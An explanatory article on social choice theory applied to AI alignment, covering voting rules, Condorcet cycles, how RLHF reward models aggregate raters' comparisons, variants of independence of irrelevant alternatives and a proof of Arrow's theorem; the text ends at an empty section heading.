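# Combining the preferences of several AI agents or principals, and whether the ranking survives a change of options

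## Combining several preferences into one ranking

When an AI assistant acts for several people who want different things, some procedure has to turn their preferences into one decision. Social choice theory is the study of such procedures. It goes back to 18th-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda disagreed about how to count votes, and it took its modern form after the economist Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1951. Most of the theory concerns elections and committees, but researchers have more recently applied it to training language models.

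Suppose the assistant serves five people and must rank three actions, A, B and C. From best to worst, three people rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Action A has the most first places, but two people like it least.

A *principal* is a person, group or agent whose preferences the system should serve; voting theorists say "voter". An *option* is a candidate action or response, and the *option set* is all the options under consideration at one time. A *profile* lists every principal's preferences over the option set. An *aggregation rule* turns a profile into one collective ranking, one choice, or one lottery over the options.

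Under the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, an aggregation rule assigns an outcome to each profile. Five principals who rank three options without ties can form 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles. A rule can assign any of six rankings to each profile, so there are 6⁷⁷⁷⁶ possible rules, and allowing ties would add more. Most of these rules are absurd, so theorists narrow the field by stating conditions that a sensible rule should meet.

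The table also covers a fixed set of principals and a fixed set of options. A table for A, B and C does not determine what the assistant should do when only A and B are available, or when somebody proposes D. Consistency between the rule's answers for different option sets is a separate requirement.

### Majority comparison and the Borda rule

Combining preferences is easier with two options than with three or more. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of preferences, treats all principals and both options equally, and responds to added support.

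The natural extension is to take the options two at a time and ask which of each pair the majority prefers. In the example the counts are:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 |
| A and C | 3 | 2 |
| B and C | 5 | 0 |

So majority comparison yields the ranking A, B, C. A is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. A rule has *majority consistency* if it returns the majority's ranking whenever the pairwise results form a ranking. The *Copeland rule* ranks options by the number of pairwise majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so the Copeland ranking is also A, B, C.

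The *Borda rule* gives points for position. With three options, each principal awards 2 points to the top option, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the last:

| Option | From the three who rank A, B, C | From the two who rank B, C, A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Now B comes first. The two rules disagree because Copeland counts only which option wins each pairwise contest, while Borda takes the margin into account. An option's Borda total is also the number of times a principal prefers it to another option. A gets 3 against B and 3 against C, for a total of 6, while B gets only 2 against A but all 5 against C, for a total of 7. B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A, so B leads only because C is among the options, even though nobody ranks C first.

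The case for A is that it would win a head-to-head vote against any rival, and the case for B is that it is nobody's last choice. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, and they note the common complaint that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones.

Changing the points can make A win the five-principal example, but no choice of points works in every case. If last place earns nothing, A wins that example only when a first place is worth more than three times a second place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reproduces an example with 81 voters that Condorcet published in 1785. A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily. Yet A has 31 first places and 39 second places, B has 39 and 31, and both have 11 last places. Any points system that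 puts A ahead of B must therefore give second place more points than first.

Defenders of the Borda rule, notably the mathematician Donald Saari, draw the opposite conclusion from the same 81 voters. Thirty of them divide evenly among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and three more divide evenly among the reverse orders. Within each group, every option is ranked first, second and third equally often, so Saari argues that these rankings cancel out. Among the remaining 48 voters, B beats A by 28 to 20. The five-principal profile contains no complete group of this kind, so the argument in this form does not help B there. Anyone who accepts the cancellation must also give up always electing a Condorcet winner when one exists, because Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no rule can do both.

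*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three well-known voting rules pick three different winners. Borda puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which works from the pairwise majorities and discards the weakest when they conflict, puts B first.

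### Condorcet cycles

Pairwise majority comparisons do not always produce a ranking. For example, three principals might rank three actions in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, even though each principal's ranking is consistent. The Copeland rule gives every option one win and the Borda rule gives every option 3 points, so both return a three-way tie.

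An assistant that compared the actions two at a time, keeping the majority's favourite at each step, would not notice anything wrong, but whoever set the order of comparison could determine its final choice. If it started with A against B, A would win and then lose to C, so it would choose C. If it started with B against C, B would win and then lose to A, so it would choose A. If it started with C against A, C would win and then lose to B, so it would choose B.

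How often cycles occur depends on where the preferences come from. Three principals ranking three options can form 216 profiles, of which 12 (about 6%) are cyclic. If every profile is equally likely, the share of cyclic profiles rises with the number of principals and options, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Real people's preferences are not random draws, so figures that assume equal likelihood are a poor guide to any particular population.

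### Unanimity, and what a ranking leaves out

*Unanimity*, also known as the Pareto condition, requires that if every principal prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places it higher. This is a much weaker requirement than majority consistency. All five principals prefer B to C, and both Borda and majority comparison rank B above C. The condition doesn't constrain the order of A and B, because the principals disagree about them.

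Some familiar procedures fail even the weak requirement that if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking should place it higher. If five principals all ranked three actions in the order A, B, C, a rule that counted only first places would give A five votes and B and C none. B and C would therefore tie, although everyone prefers B to C.

Everything so far uses only rankings, which show that a principal prefers A to B but not by how much. A numerical *utility* adds that information. Suppose each principal scores the actions from 0 to 10, and the two who rank A last give B 10, C 9 and A 0. If the other three give A 10, B 9 and C 0, the totals are 47 for B, 30 for A and 18 for C. If those three instead give B only 1 point, B's total falls to 23 and A has the highest total, even though every principal's ranking is unchanged.

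That seems a good reason to collect utilities whenever possible, but adding them up assumes that a point means the same thing for each principal. Multiplying one person's scores by ten leaves their ranking unchanged but increases their influence on the total tenfold. Arrow thought comparisons between people's utilities had no meaning, so he built his framework on rankings. Amartya Sen, who later extended that framework, argued that a planner judging social welfare may be justified in using more information than rankings provide, and may even need it. Using only rankings is easier to defend in a vote, where they are often all that one can collect.

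### How a reward model combines raters' comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training language models on human judgements, combines preferences, although nobody designed it as a voting rule. In its usual form, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, RLHF begins with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and, typically, from examples of good answers.

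Developers first collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. Some developers ask for a ranking of several responses and then split it into pairs. The candidates usually come from a language model, so the option set is whichever responses the developers happened to sample from an effectively unlimited number.

They then fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each response a numerical score. To get from comparisons to scores they need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

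$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when y scores 1 higher, and 88% when y scores 2 higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice this means minimising a sum with one term for each comparison,

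$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

where y⁺ is the response the rater preferred and y⁻ the one the rater rejected. If the preferred response leads by 2, the term is about 0.13. If it trails by 2, the term is about 2.13. The reward model is typically a neural network, so it can go on to score responses that no rater has seen.

Suppose the five principals are the raters and compare only A and B, with three choosing A and two choosing B. The best fit puts A ahead by the logarithm of 3/2, or about 0.41, because that lead implies a 60% chance of preferring A. The fit would be the same if all five raters were wavering and leaned slightly towards A, or if three firmly preferred A and two firmly preferred B. A single shared score cannot separate noise from disagreement, and the standard method treats the disagreement as noise. Conitzer and colleagues therefore call the result an opaque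 or flawed form of preference aggregation when the raters are diverse. With more than two responses, the fitted scores implicitly rank them by Borda count under idealised conditions.

In the last step, developers tune the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. For a given prompt the tuned model π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

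The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_base. A larger β weakens this penalty, so the model can move further from π_base to raise its average score.

If training reached the exact optimum, each response's new probability would be proportional to its old one multiplied by e^{βr(y)}. Suppose A and B were equally likely at the start. With β at 1, A's reward lead of 0.41 makes it one and a half times as likely as B, which matches the raters' three-to-two split. With β at 10, A is about 58 times as likely, so the tuned model almost never produces B, even though the rewards reflect only a mild majority for A.

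### Who the principals can be

The mathematics requires only a ranking or a set of scores from each principal, so developers have a good deal of freedom in choosing the principals. The obvious choices are users and others whom the system affects, but there are usually too many to consult, and some, such as small children, need somebody to speak for them. Developers have mostly relied instead on paid raters recruited through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. How well these raters represent everyone else depends on who they are.

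Conitzer and colleagues sketch a way to separate the two roles. Developers would train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, run it for a sample of imagined people who resemble the affected population, and combine the predicted ratings using a rule they had chosen openly. The main weakness is presumably that the predictions may not hold for people unlike the original raters.

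The preferences to be combined can come from sources other than people. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses against a written list of principles, and each principle can be regarded as a voter. Conitzer and colleagues suggest learning a separate rating for each principle and then learning how to combine the ratings. A developer with separate reward functions for helpfulness, humour and toxicity also has to combine them, even if every rater agrees about all three. The principals could also be AI agents that act for different people and must agree on a joint plan, with each agent ranking the available plans.

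A condition that suits one kind of principal may not suit another. Equal treatment is a natural requirement when the principals are citizens, but it is much less clear that a principle against causing serious harm should count for no more than a principle in favour of short answers. Conitzer and colleagues allow that experience might justify giving even some human raters extra weight. Reward functions have a practical advantage over people because they produce numerical scores that nobody has to elicit. But a lead of 2 on a helpfulness score can't be compared with a lead of 2 on a toxicity score until somebody chooses a common unit.

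## Different conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

Many writers would say that the Borda count fails *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) here because C's presence puts B ahead of A. But economists, psychologists and voting theorists have used that name, or a close variant of it, for at least five different conditions. Some restrict how the result may change when an option is removed, while others restrict how it may change when people change their minds about that option. A rule can meet one condition and fail another, so the claim that a system "satisfies IIA" means little unless the writer says which condition they mean.

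### Three changes to the five-principal profile

Three principals rank the actions in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. The table gives the Borda totals for this profile and two slightly altered versions.

| Profile | A | B | C | Borda ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 7 | 2 | B, A, C |
| C deleted | 3 | 2 | – | A, B |
| The two principals switch to B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 | A, B, C |

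If C is removed and everyone's preferences stay the same, the Borda rule becomes a simple majority vote, and A beats B by 3 to 2.

In the last row all three actions remain available, but the two principals who ranked A last now rank C last. A overtakes B by 8 to 7, even though every principal still ranks A and B in the same order.

The remaining change is adding an option. C is directly below B in all five rankings, so it is like a slightly worse copy of B. Suppose the assistant starts with only A and B, where A wins, and somebody then proposes C. B gains 5 points because everyone prefers it to C, while A gains only 3, so B now wins. Anyone who wants B to win can therefore help it by proposing an inferior version of B.

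### Arrow's independence

Write R for a profile, f(R) for the collective ranking, and R|{x,y} for the part of the profile that concerns only x and y. Arrow's independence requires, for every pair of options and any two profiles R and R* over the same option set, that

$$R|_{\{x,y\}} = R^*|_{\{x,y\}} \;\Rightarrow\; f(R)|_{\{x,y\}} = f(R^*)|_{\{x,y\}}$$

The options stay fixed while the preferences vary. The Borda rule violates this condition because moving C to last place changes how the rule ranks A and B, even though everyone's preference between A and B stays the same.

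This is the standard modern wording, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Arrow's own version concerned choices from any subset of the options. It requires that if two profiles agree about the members of a subset, the best options in that subset are the same under both. The two versions are equivalent when all choices come from one collective ranking. Blin's *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives* (1976) suggests that "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name.

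Blin also shows that the condition requires a rule to decide each pair separately. Five principals without ties can divide over A and B in 2⁵ = 32 ways. An independent rule for three options therefore needs only three tables of 32 rows, one for each pair, whereas a general rule needs a table of 7,776 rows. It is difficult to ensure that the results from the three tables always form a ranking, and Arrow's theorem makes this difficulty precise.

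Arrow's independence does not require a rule to treat different pairs of options alike. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposal would move some money from Peter to Paul. In one case Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and in another Peter is the poor one. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases, yet an independent rule may approve the first transfer and reject the second. A condition called strong neutrality would forbid that. Critics who object to ignoring everything except preferences should object to neutrality, because Arrow's independence allows a rule to consider other facts about the options.

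### Option-set consistency

Now hold the preferences fixed and vary the options. Let C(S) be the option or options that a rule chooses from the set S. Option-set consistency, which Amartya Sen called property alpha, requires that

$$x \in S \subseteq T \ \text{ and } \ x \in C(T) \;\Rightarrow\; x \in C(S)$$

The condition requires that an option chosen from a large set also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. If the rule always picks exactly one option, removing losing options can't change the winner. If the rule allows ties, another option may join the winners after a removal. The five-principal profile gives a violation, because B wins when all three actions are available but loses to A when C is deleted.

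John Nash imposed the same requirement on bargaining: if the parties would settle on some outcome, they should still settle on it when other outcomes become unavailable. The economists' term "Arrow's choice axiom" is also misleading, because it refers to a condition on removing options. Lahiri (1995), in *A Comment on Nashs Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Assumption for Choice Problems*, notes that the axiom is equivalent to Nash's condition when every choice is a single option.

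Charles Plott's *path independence* requires that someone who divides the options into batches, picks a winner from each and then chooses among the winners gets the same result however they divide them. An assistant facing a long list of actions might well work this way. In the example, a Borda count on A and B selects A, which then beats C by 3 to 2, but a single Borda count on all three selects B. For rules that pick one option, path independence and option-set consistency are equivalent.

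### When the two conditions coincide

Suppose the assistant has already ranked A, B and C when C becomes unavailable. It can cross C off the existing ranking, or it can apply the rule again to only A and B. Under the Borda rule, crossing off C leaves B on top, while recounting puts A on top.

Crossing unavailable options off the old list satisfies option-set consistency under any rule, because the top item on a fixed list stays on top when others are removed. But the result can still depend on opinions about C. B is ahead of A on the old list only because two principals rank C above A. A fresh count avoids this dependence by using only preferences about A and B, but it may disagree with the old list.

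The two procedures agree for every profile and every smaller set S when

$$f(R)|_S = f(R|_S)$$

The left side is the full ranking restricted to S, and the right side is the rule recomputed on S. Any rule that passes this test also satisfies Arrow's independence. If two profiles agree on x and y, recomputing on x and y alone gives the same result for both, and each full ranking must match that result.

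Conversely, Arrow's independence does not imply stability under removal. A procedure could let one principal dictate the ranking whenever there are three options and a different principal dictate it whenever there are two. This procedure satisfies Arrow's independence for each option set, yet deleting one of three options can reverse the order of the other two, because Arrow's independence restricts the rule for each option set separately. It yields stability under removal only if the ranking of a smaller set is defined as the full ranking with the removed options left out.

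### Arrow's dead candidate

Arrow caused some of the confusion. To motivate his condition, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the poll, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. He also gave an example in which three voters award 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four candidates. Two voters rank them X, Y, Z, W and the third ranks them Z, W, X, Y, so X wins with 10 points to Z's 8. If Y drops out and the voters award 3, 2 and 1 points instead, X and Z tie with 7 points each.

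Nobody's preferences change in either story. Plott and Bengt Hansson both pointed out that the example removes an option, whereas Arrow's condition concerns changes in preferences. Hansson argued that Arrow had mistaken his condition for a different one, though Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later disputed this. In 1973 Paramesh Ray published a paper on the confusion. Blin reports that it clarified how Arrow's condition relates to similarly named ones in economics and psychology, including those of Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak and of Duncan Luce.

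The slip matters less than it might seem, because the story supports a stronger condition than the one Arrow stated. Anyone who thinks that a new count of the survivors should always reproduce their old order accepts the equation above, which implies Arrow's independence.

The removal reading is still in use. Usher (2017), in *Interpreting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the theorem is really about spoilers, candidates who cannot win but whose presence changes the result between two others. Arrow's theorem does imply, by the argument just given, that no acceptable rule is free of spoilers, but the theorem itself is about a fixed set of candidates.

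### Luce's ratio condition

Luce, a psychologist, was interested in people who do not always make the same choice. Write P(x | S) for the probability of choosing x from the set S. His condition, published in 1959, requires that

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}$$

whenever S and T both contain x and y. If A is one and a half times as likely as B when they are the only options, it must stay one and a half times as likely whatever else becomes available.

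The condition leaves only one form for the probabilities. Give each option a weight v equal to its chance of selection from the full set. Because the ratios never change and the probabilities in each set must sum to 1,

$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} v(y)}$$

Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) describe the ratio condition as characterising Luce's model. With v(x) = e^{r(x)} and only two options, Luce's model becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, therefore identify the ratio condition in current RLHF methods. They argue that human preferences about text violate it because almost any message has others that mean nearly the same thing.

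A group can violate the ratio condition even when each member is perfectly consistent. If one of the five principals is picked at random to choose between A and C, the choice is A with probability 60% and C with probability 40%. When B is added, the two principals who would have chosen C choose B instead, so A stays at 60%, B gets 40% and C falls to zero. The odds between A and C are therefore no longer 3 to 2. A little random error in the principals' choices would keep C's probability above zero but would not restore those odds.

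The ratio condition does imply a form of consistency across option sets. Each option's weight is fixed, so the most likely choice from a large set is also the most likely choice from any subset that contains it.

### Clones and neighbours

Two further conditions each rule out only some effects of other options. Tideman proposed *clone independence* in 1987. A group of options are clones if no principal ranks an option outside the group between them. Deleting one clone while at least one other remains must not change whether an option outside the group wins. In the five-principal profile, B and C are clones, and deleting C makes A the Borda winner, so the Borda rule violates this condition. The definition of clones refers only to rankings, so B and C might be quite different actions that all five principals happened to rank next to each other. This is much more likely with five principals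 than with five thousand.

A near-copy can help the original option under the Borda rule, but it can split the original's support under plurality, which counts only first places. Suppose nine principals choose by plurality. Four rank the options B, A, C, three rank them A, C, B, and two rank them C, A, B. B wins with 4 first places to A's 3 and C's 2. A and C are clones, and without C, A beats B 5 to 4.

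Stability under removal does not by itself imply clone independence. A rule that always ranks the options B, A, C, whatever anyone prefers, never reorders the remaining options when one is removed. But if B and C are clones, deleting B makes A the winner, which violates clone independence. The implication holds for rules that treat all options equally, because clones then have the same pairwise result against every option outside the clone set.

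*Local independence* comes from the economist Peyton Young. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young (1994) requires that a block of options next to each other in the collective ranking keep the same order when the rule ignores all other options. In symbols, f(R)|_I = f(R|_I), but only for blocks I of neighbours in f(R). For example, deleting the last-placed option must not change the order of the rest. The Borda rule fails even this, since C comes last in its ranking and deleting C reverses the other two.

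Young shows that the *Kemeny rule* satisfies this condition. The rule returns the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise opinions among the principals. His example is a cycle from Condorcet with 60 voters and three policies against crime. Hiring police beats longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats police by 35 to 25. The ranking with longer sentences first, training second and police third agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 opinions, more than any other, so the Kemeny rule selects it.

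If training drops out, police beats sentences, reversing their order. Local independence allows this because training stood between them. Dropping either the top or the bottom policy leaves the others in the same order. To prove this in general, suppose some block of neighbours in the ranking had a better order when considered alone. Using that order within the full ranking would increase the total agreement without affecting any other pair, so the original ranking could not have been the best.

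### Which rules meet which conditions

The table assumes that the rule runs afresh on each option set. It omits Luce's condition, since none of these rules returns probabilities.

| Rule | Arrow's independence | Option-set consistency | Clone independence | Local independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | No | No |
| Borda | No | No | No | No |
| Copeland | No | No | No | No |
| Kemeny | No | No | No | Yes |
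| Ranked pairs | No | No | Yes, with a suitable tie-break | Yes |
| Sum of scores on a fixed absolute scale | Yes, for scores | Yes | Yes, if copies get equal scores | Yes |

The same argument explains every "No" under option-set consistency. With two options, each of the first five rules is a majority vote. If one option wins in a Condorcet cycle over three options, a majority prefers another option to it, and deleting the third option makes that other option the winner. If all three tie, deleting one makes one of the remaining two lose.

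The five-principal profile shows that the Borda rule violates all four conditions, and the nine-principal profile shows the same for plurality. Plurality violates Arrow's independence because, if the two principals who rank C first switch to A, C, B, A leads B by 5 to 4 even though nobody has changed their ranking of A against B.

Under the Copeland rule, the three-principal cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A produces a three-way tie. Moving C to the bottom of every ranking puts A strictly ahead of B, which violates Arrow's independence. Adding a copy of B directly below B in each ranking instead gives A and B two wins each and C only one. The copy removes C from the tie, so clone independence fails. Local independence also fails in this case, because A and B share the top two places but A beats B when they are the only options.

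The crime policies show that the Kemeny rule fails the remaining conditions. Moving training to the bottom of all 60 rankings puts police above longer sentences, although no one has changed how they rank those two against each other. The rule also fails the clone condition, as we can see by adding a copy of longer sentences directly below the original in each of the initial rankings. Police beats sentences by a margin of 6, so a ranking with sentences and its copy on top now overrides two such margins, or 12 in all. Putting police first instead overrides only training's margin of 10 over police, so police moves into first place.

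Ranked pairs keeps sentences on top in that example because it compares majorities one at a time and never adds their margins. Zavist and Tideman (1989) found in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* that the rule is independent of clones except in a small set of cases, and that a particular tie-breaking rule removes those exceptions. Ranked pairs also satisfies local independence, according to Electowiki, a reference site on voting methods.

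The claim in the last row of the table depends on its exact wording. According to Electowiki, score-based methods satisfy independence only if voters use an absolute scale that doesn't depend on who is running. A principal who always gives the best available action 10 and the worst 0 may change the remaining scores when an action is removed. Summed scores also fail Arrow's condition as he stated it, because a change in scores can change the combined ranking even if every principal's own ranking stays the same.

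A rule with a "No" can still fail only rarely in practice. Grofman observes in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* that a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner will still elect it after any of the other options are removed. In the five-principal profile, the Copeland rule, the Kemeny rule and ranked pairs therefore all choose A with or without C. Removing a losing option can change their winner only when there is no Condorcet winner, whereas it can change the plurality or Borda winner even when there is one.

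### Whether independence is worth having

Condorcet complained that the Borda rule "takes into account elements which should be ignored", in an essay of 1788 that Young quotes. In his example with 81 voters, ten of the 39 who put A second prefer A to B, but only one of the 31 who put B second prefers B to A. A points system ignores this difference because it gives every second place the same value, and so comparisons with C decide between A and B.

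Young gives two practical reasons for wanting independence. First, it lets people decide among the options in front of them without worrying about every option they might have considered. This matters a good deal for a language model, whose possible responses are practically unlimited. Second, it protects against strategists who add options to change the result. In one of his examples, 100 voters give three serious options Borda totals of 117, 105 and 78. Adding three options that each lose to all the serious ones by majority reverses the order of the original three. The Kemeny rule ranks the original three in the same order with or without the added options.

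Principals can also exploit the existing options by misreporting how they rank them. Suppose the two principals in the running example really prefer B to A and A to C. If they report this honestly, A wins the Borda count by 8 to 7. If they report B, C, A instead, B wins by 7 to 6. Blin thinks preventing such manipulation is the strongest reason for independence and attributes the same motive to Condorcet. He reports that Borda replied that his system was only for honest men. This argument for independence is limited because, with three or more options, every rule that selects a single winner is open to some manipulation unless it is dictatorial or excludes all but two options from winning.

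Arrow later defended the condition differently, arguing that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. Hansson objected that this only supports ignoring the options that are unavailable in a given situation, and Arrow's condition requires much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar point that Gerry Mackie made using the American presidential election of 2000. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln seem irrelevant to the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore, but Arrow's condition also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and about whom their preferences were as observable as those about Bush and Gore. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls the condition "an unfortunate idea" for ethical aggregation and blames it on unreflective positivism.

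The main reply to all these arguments is that other options carry information. Blin adapts an example from Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant sees steak and spaghetti on the menu and orders steak as the safer dish. If lobster is on the menu too, the diner may infer that the kitchen is good and order spaghetti. This sensible switch violates option-set consistency but not Arrow's independence, because the lobster has changed the diner's preference between the other two dishes.

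Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, considers Arrow's condition too strict because rankings of other options may also reveal how strongly people feel. In the five-principal profile, two principals place C between B and A, while the other three place nothing between A and B. The two may care more about the difference between A and B, but their rankings are weak evidence of this, since they might be almost indifferent among all three actions.

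Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a method for combining rankings must let other options have some influence on how it ranks A against B if it is to avoid dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes. How much influence those options should have seems to depend on how they got on the list. If C was there for unrelated reasons, its position may indicate how far apart two people consider A and B. But if a supporter of B proposed C because everyone would rank it just below B, its position shows only that the supporter correctly predicted the rankings.

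## Arrow's theorem, its proof and its reach

The Borda rule lets opinions about C affect the order of A and B. Majority comparison ignores those opinions but sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Arrow proved that this trade-off is general. With three or more options, any rule that decides each pair separately, respects unanimity and always returns a ranking must always follow the same principal's preferences.

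### The exact statement

Take at least three options and a finite number of principals. Arrow's theorem concerns every aggregation rule with these properties:

- It gives a result for every possible profile (*unrestricted domain*).
- The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- It satisfies unanimity.
- It satisfies Arrow's independence.

A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of options. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as high as B and B is at least as high as C, A is also at least as high as C. According to the theorem, every such rule has a *dictator*, a principal d for whom

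$$x \succ_d y \;\Rightarrow\; x \succ y$$

for every pair of options and in every profile. Here ≻_d is the dictator's strict preference and ≻ is the collective one. Many authors list the absence of a dictator as a further condition and conclude that no rule meets them all.

A dictator is a principal who prevails in every profile, even when all the others hold the opposite ranking. In the five-principal profile, the Copeland ranking is A, B, C, which matches what three of the principals want, but none of the three is a dictator, because each would lose if enough of the others changed their minds. When there is a dictator, the other principals' preferences between two options can affect how those options are ranked only if the dictator is indifferent between them.

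### A proof in four steps

Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, shortened Arrow's argument by looking for a principal who can single-handedly move an option from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top. Below, A, B and C stand for any three options, and there may be others.

Suppose every principal puts B at the very top or the very bottom. Then the collective ranking must also put B at the top or the bottom, even if the principals are evenly split. Otherwise it would put some option A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some other option C. Now let every principal who ranks A above C move C above A, leaving B where it is. Unrestricted domain allows this new profile. Since B is at one end of every principal's ranking, the move changes nobody's order of A and B or of B and C. By independence, the collective ranking still puts A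 at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, so by transitivity it puts A at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so unanimity requires C to be strictly higher, a contradiction.

The next step finds the pivotal principal. Start with B at the bottom of every ranking, so that unanimity puts it at the bottom of the collective ranking. Then let the principals move B to the top of their own rankings, one at a time. Once they have all done so, unanimity puts B at the top. By the first step B can never be in the middle along the way, so there is a first principal whose move takes it from the bottom to the top in one jump. Call this principal the pivot. (This is where the number of principals has to be finite. In an infinite population there may be no first such person, and Peter Fishburn showed that rules without a dictator then exist, though his argument doesn't provide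 one that anybody could use.)

The pivot turns out to be a dictator over every pair that doesn't include B. Consider this profile:

| Principals | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Those who moved before the pivot | B at the top, A and C in any order |
| The pivot | A, then B, then C |
| Those who come after the pivot | A and C in any order, B at the bottom |

Everyone ranks A and B in the same order as just before the pivot moved B, when B was at the bottom of the collective ranking, so by independence the collective ranking puts A above B. Everyone ranks B and C in the same order as just after the pivot's move, when B was at the top, so it also puts B above C. By transitivity, A is then above C. The argument holds however the other principals rank A and C, so by independence the collective ranking puts A above C whenever the pivot does.

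The pivot also dictates pairs that include B, such as A and B. Repeating the argument with C in the role of B yields a principal who dictates every pair without C, including A and B. But the original pivot reversed the collective order of A and B by moving B while nobody else changed anything. That could not have happened if a different principal dictated the pair, so the dictator of A and B must be the original pivot.

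Majority rule gives an example of what the third step rules out. With five principals, the third is the pivot, because B needs three supporters. Suppose the first two rank the options B, C, A, the third ranks them A, B, C, and the last two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 1, so majority rule returns a cycle. A rule that must return a ranking, and has already put A above B and B above C, must also put A above C, although four of the five principals prefer C to A.

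Independence alone allows a rule to treat different pairs of options differently. In the example of Peter and Paul, it could approve the transfer only if Peter was the richer man. Another of Geanakoplos's proofs shows that independence and Arrow's other conditions together rule this out. Suppose the principals divide over W and Z exactly as they divide over A and B, with nobody indifferent. We can rearrange the rankings so that everyone puts W just above A and Z just below B, without changing either division. By unanimity, the rule then ranks W above A and B above Z. So if it ranks A at least as high as B, it must rank W above Z. A rule that meets Arrow's conditions therefore can't take account of who is rich unless the principals' preferences already do.

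### Giving up one condition at a time

Arrow's conditions do not conflict when there are only two options. Dropping the independence condition allows the Borda and Copeland rules, which always return a ranking, respect unanimity and treat everyone equally.

Giving up unanimity gains very little. Without it, a rule could return the ranking A, B, C whatever anyone wanted. Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that if the principals can bring about either strict order of every pair, the rule must either have a dictator or always reverse one principal's preferences. Accepting a dictator is often sensible. An assistant that works for one person should presumably follow that person's ranking, and the theorem allows this.

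A more useful escape is to give up unrestricted domain. Suppose A, B and C are proposals to spend 10, 20 and 30 dollars. Three of the five principals want to spend as little as possible, so their ranking is A, B, C. The other two think 20 dollars is right and would rather spend too much than too little, so their ranking is B, C, A. These preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each principal has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority comparison works well when preferences are single-peaked.

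The reason is easy to see with an odd number of principals. When their favourites are ordered from left to right, the middle one here is A. The middle principal and everyone whose favourite is further left prefer A to any option on its right, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to options on its left, so A beats every other option. If A is removed, the remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so the argument gives a second place, then a third, and so on. Majority comparison therefore gives a full ranking that satisfies Arrow's independence, and the order of the remaining options doesn't change when others are removed. With an even number of principals, ties can make majority preference intransitive, but it still never forms a strict cycle.

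The three principals in Condorcet's cycle cannot all have single-peaked preferences along the same line, because each option is somebody's last choice, and single-peaked preferences never put the middle of three options last. Whether real preferences are single-peaked depends on the question. Preferences about how much to spend might be, but adding a second consideration can be enough to change that. If three options differ in both cost and risk, and don't lie on a straight line when plotted against the two, people who prefer options closer to their own ideal combination can hold any of the six possible rankings.

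### Cycles, ties and oligarchies

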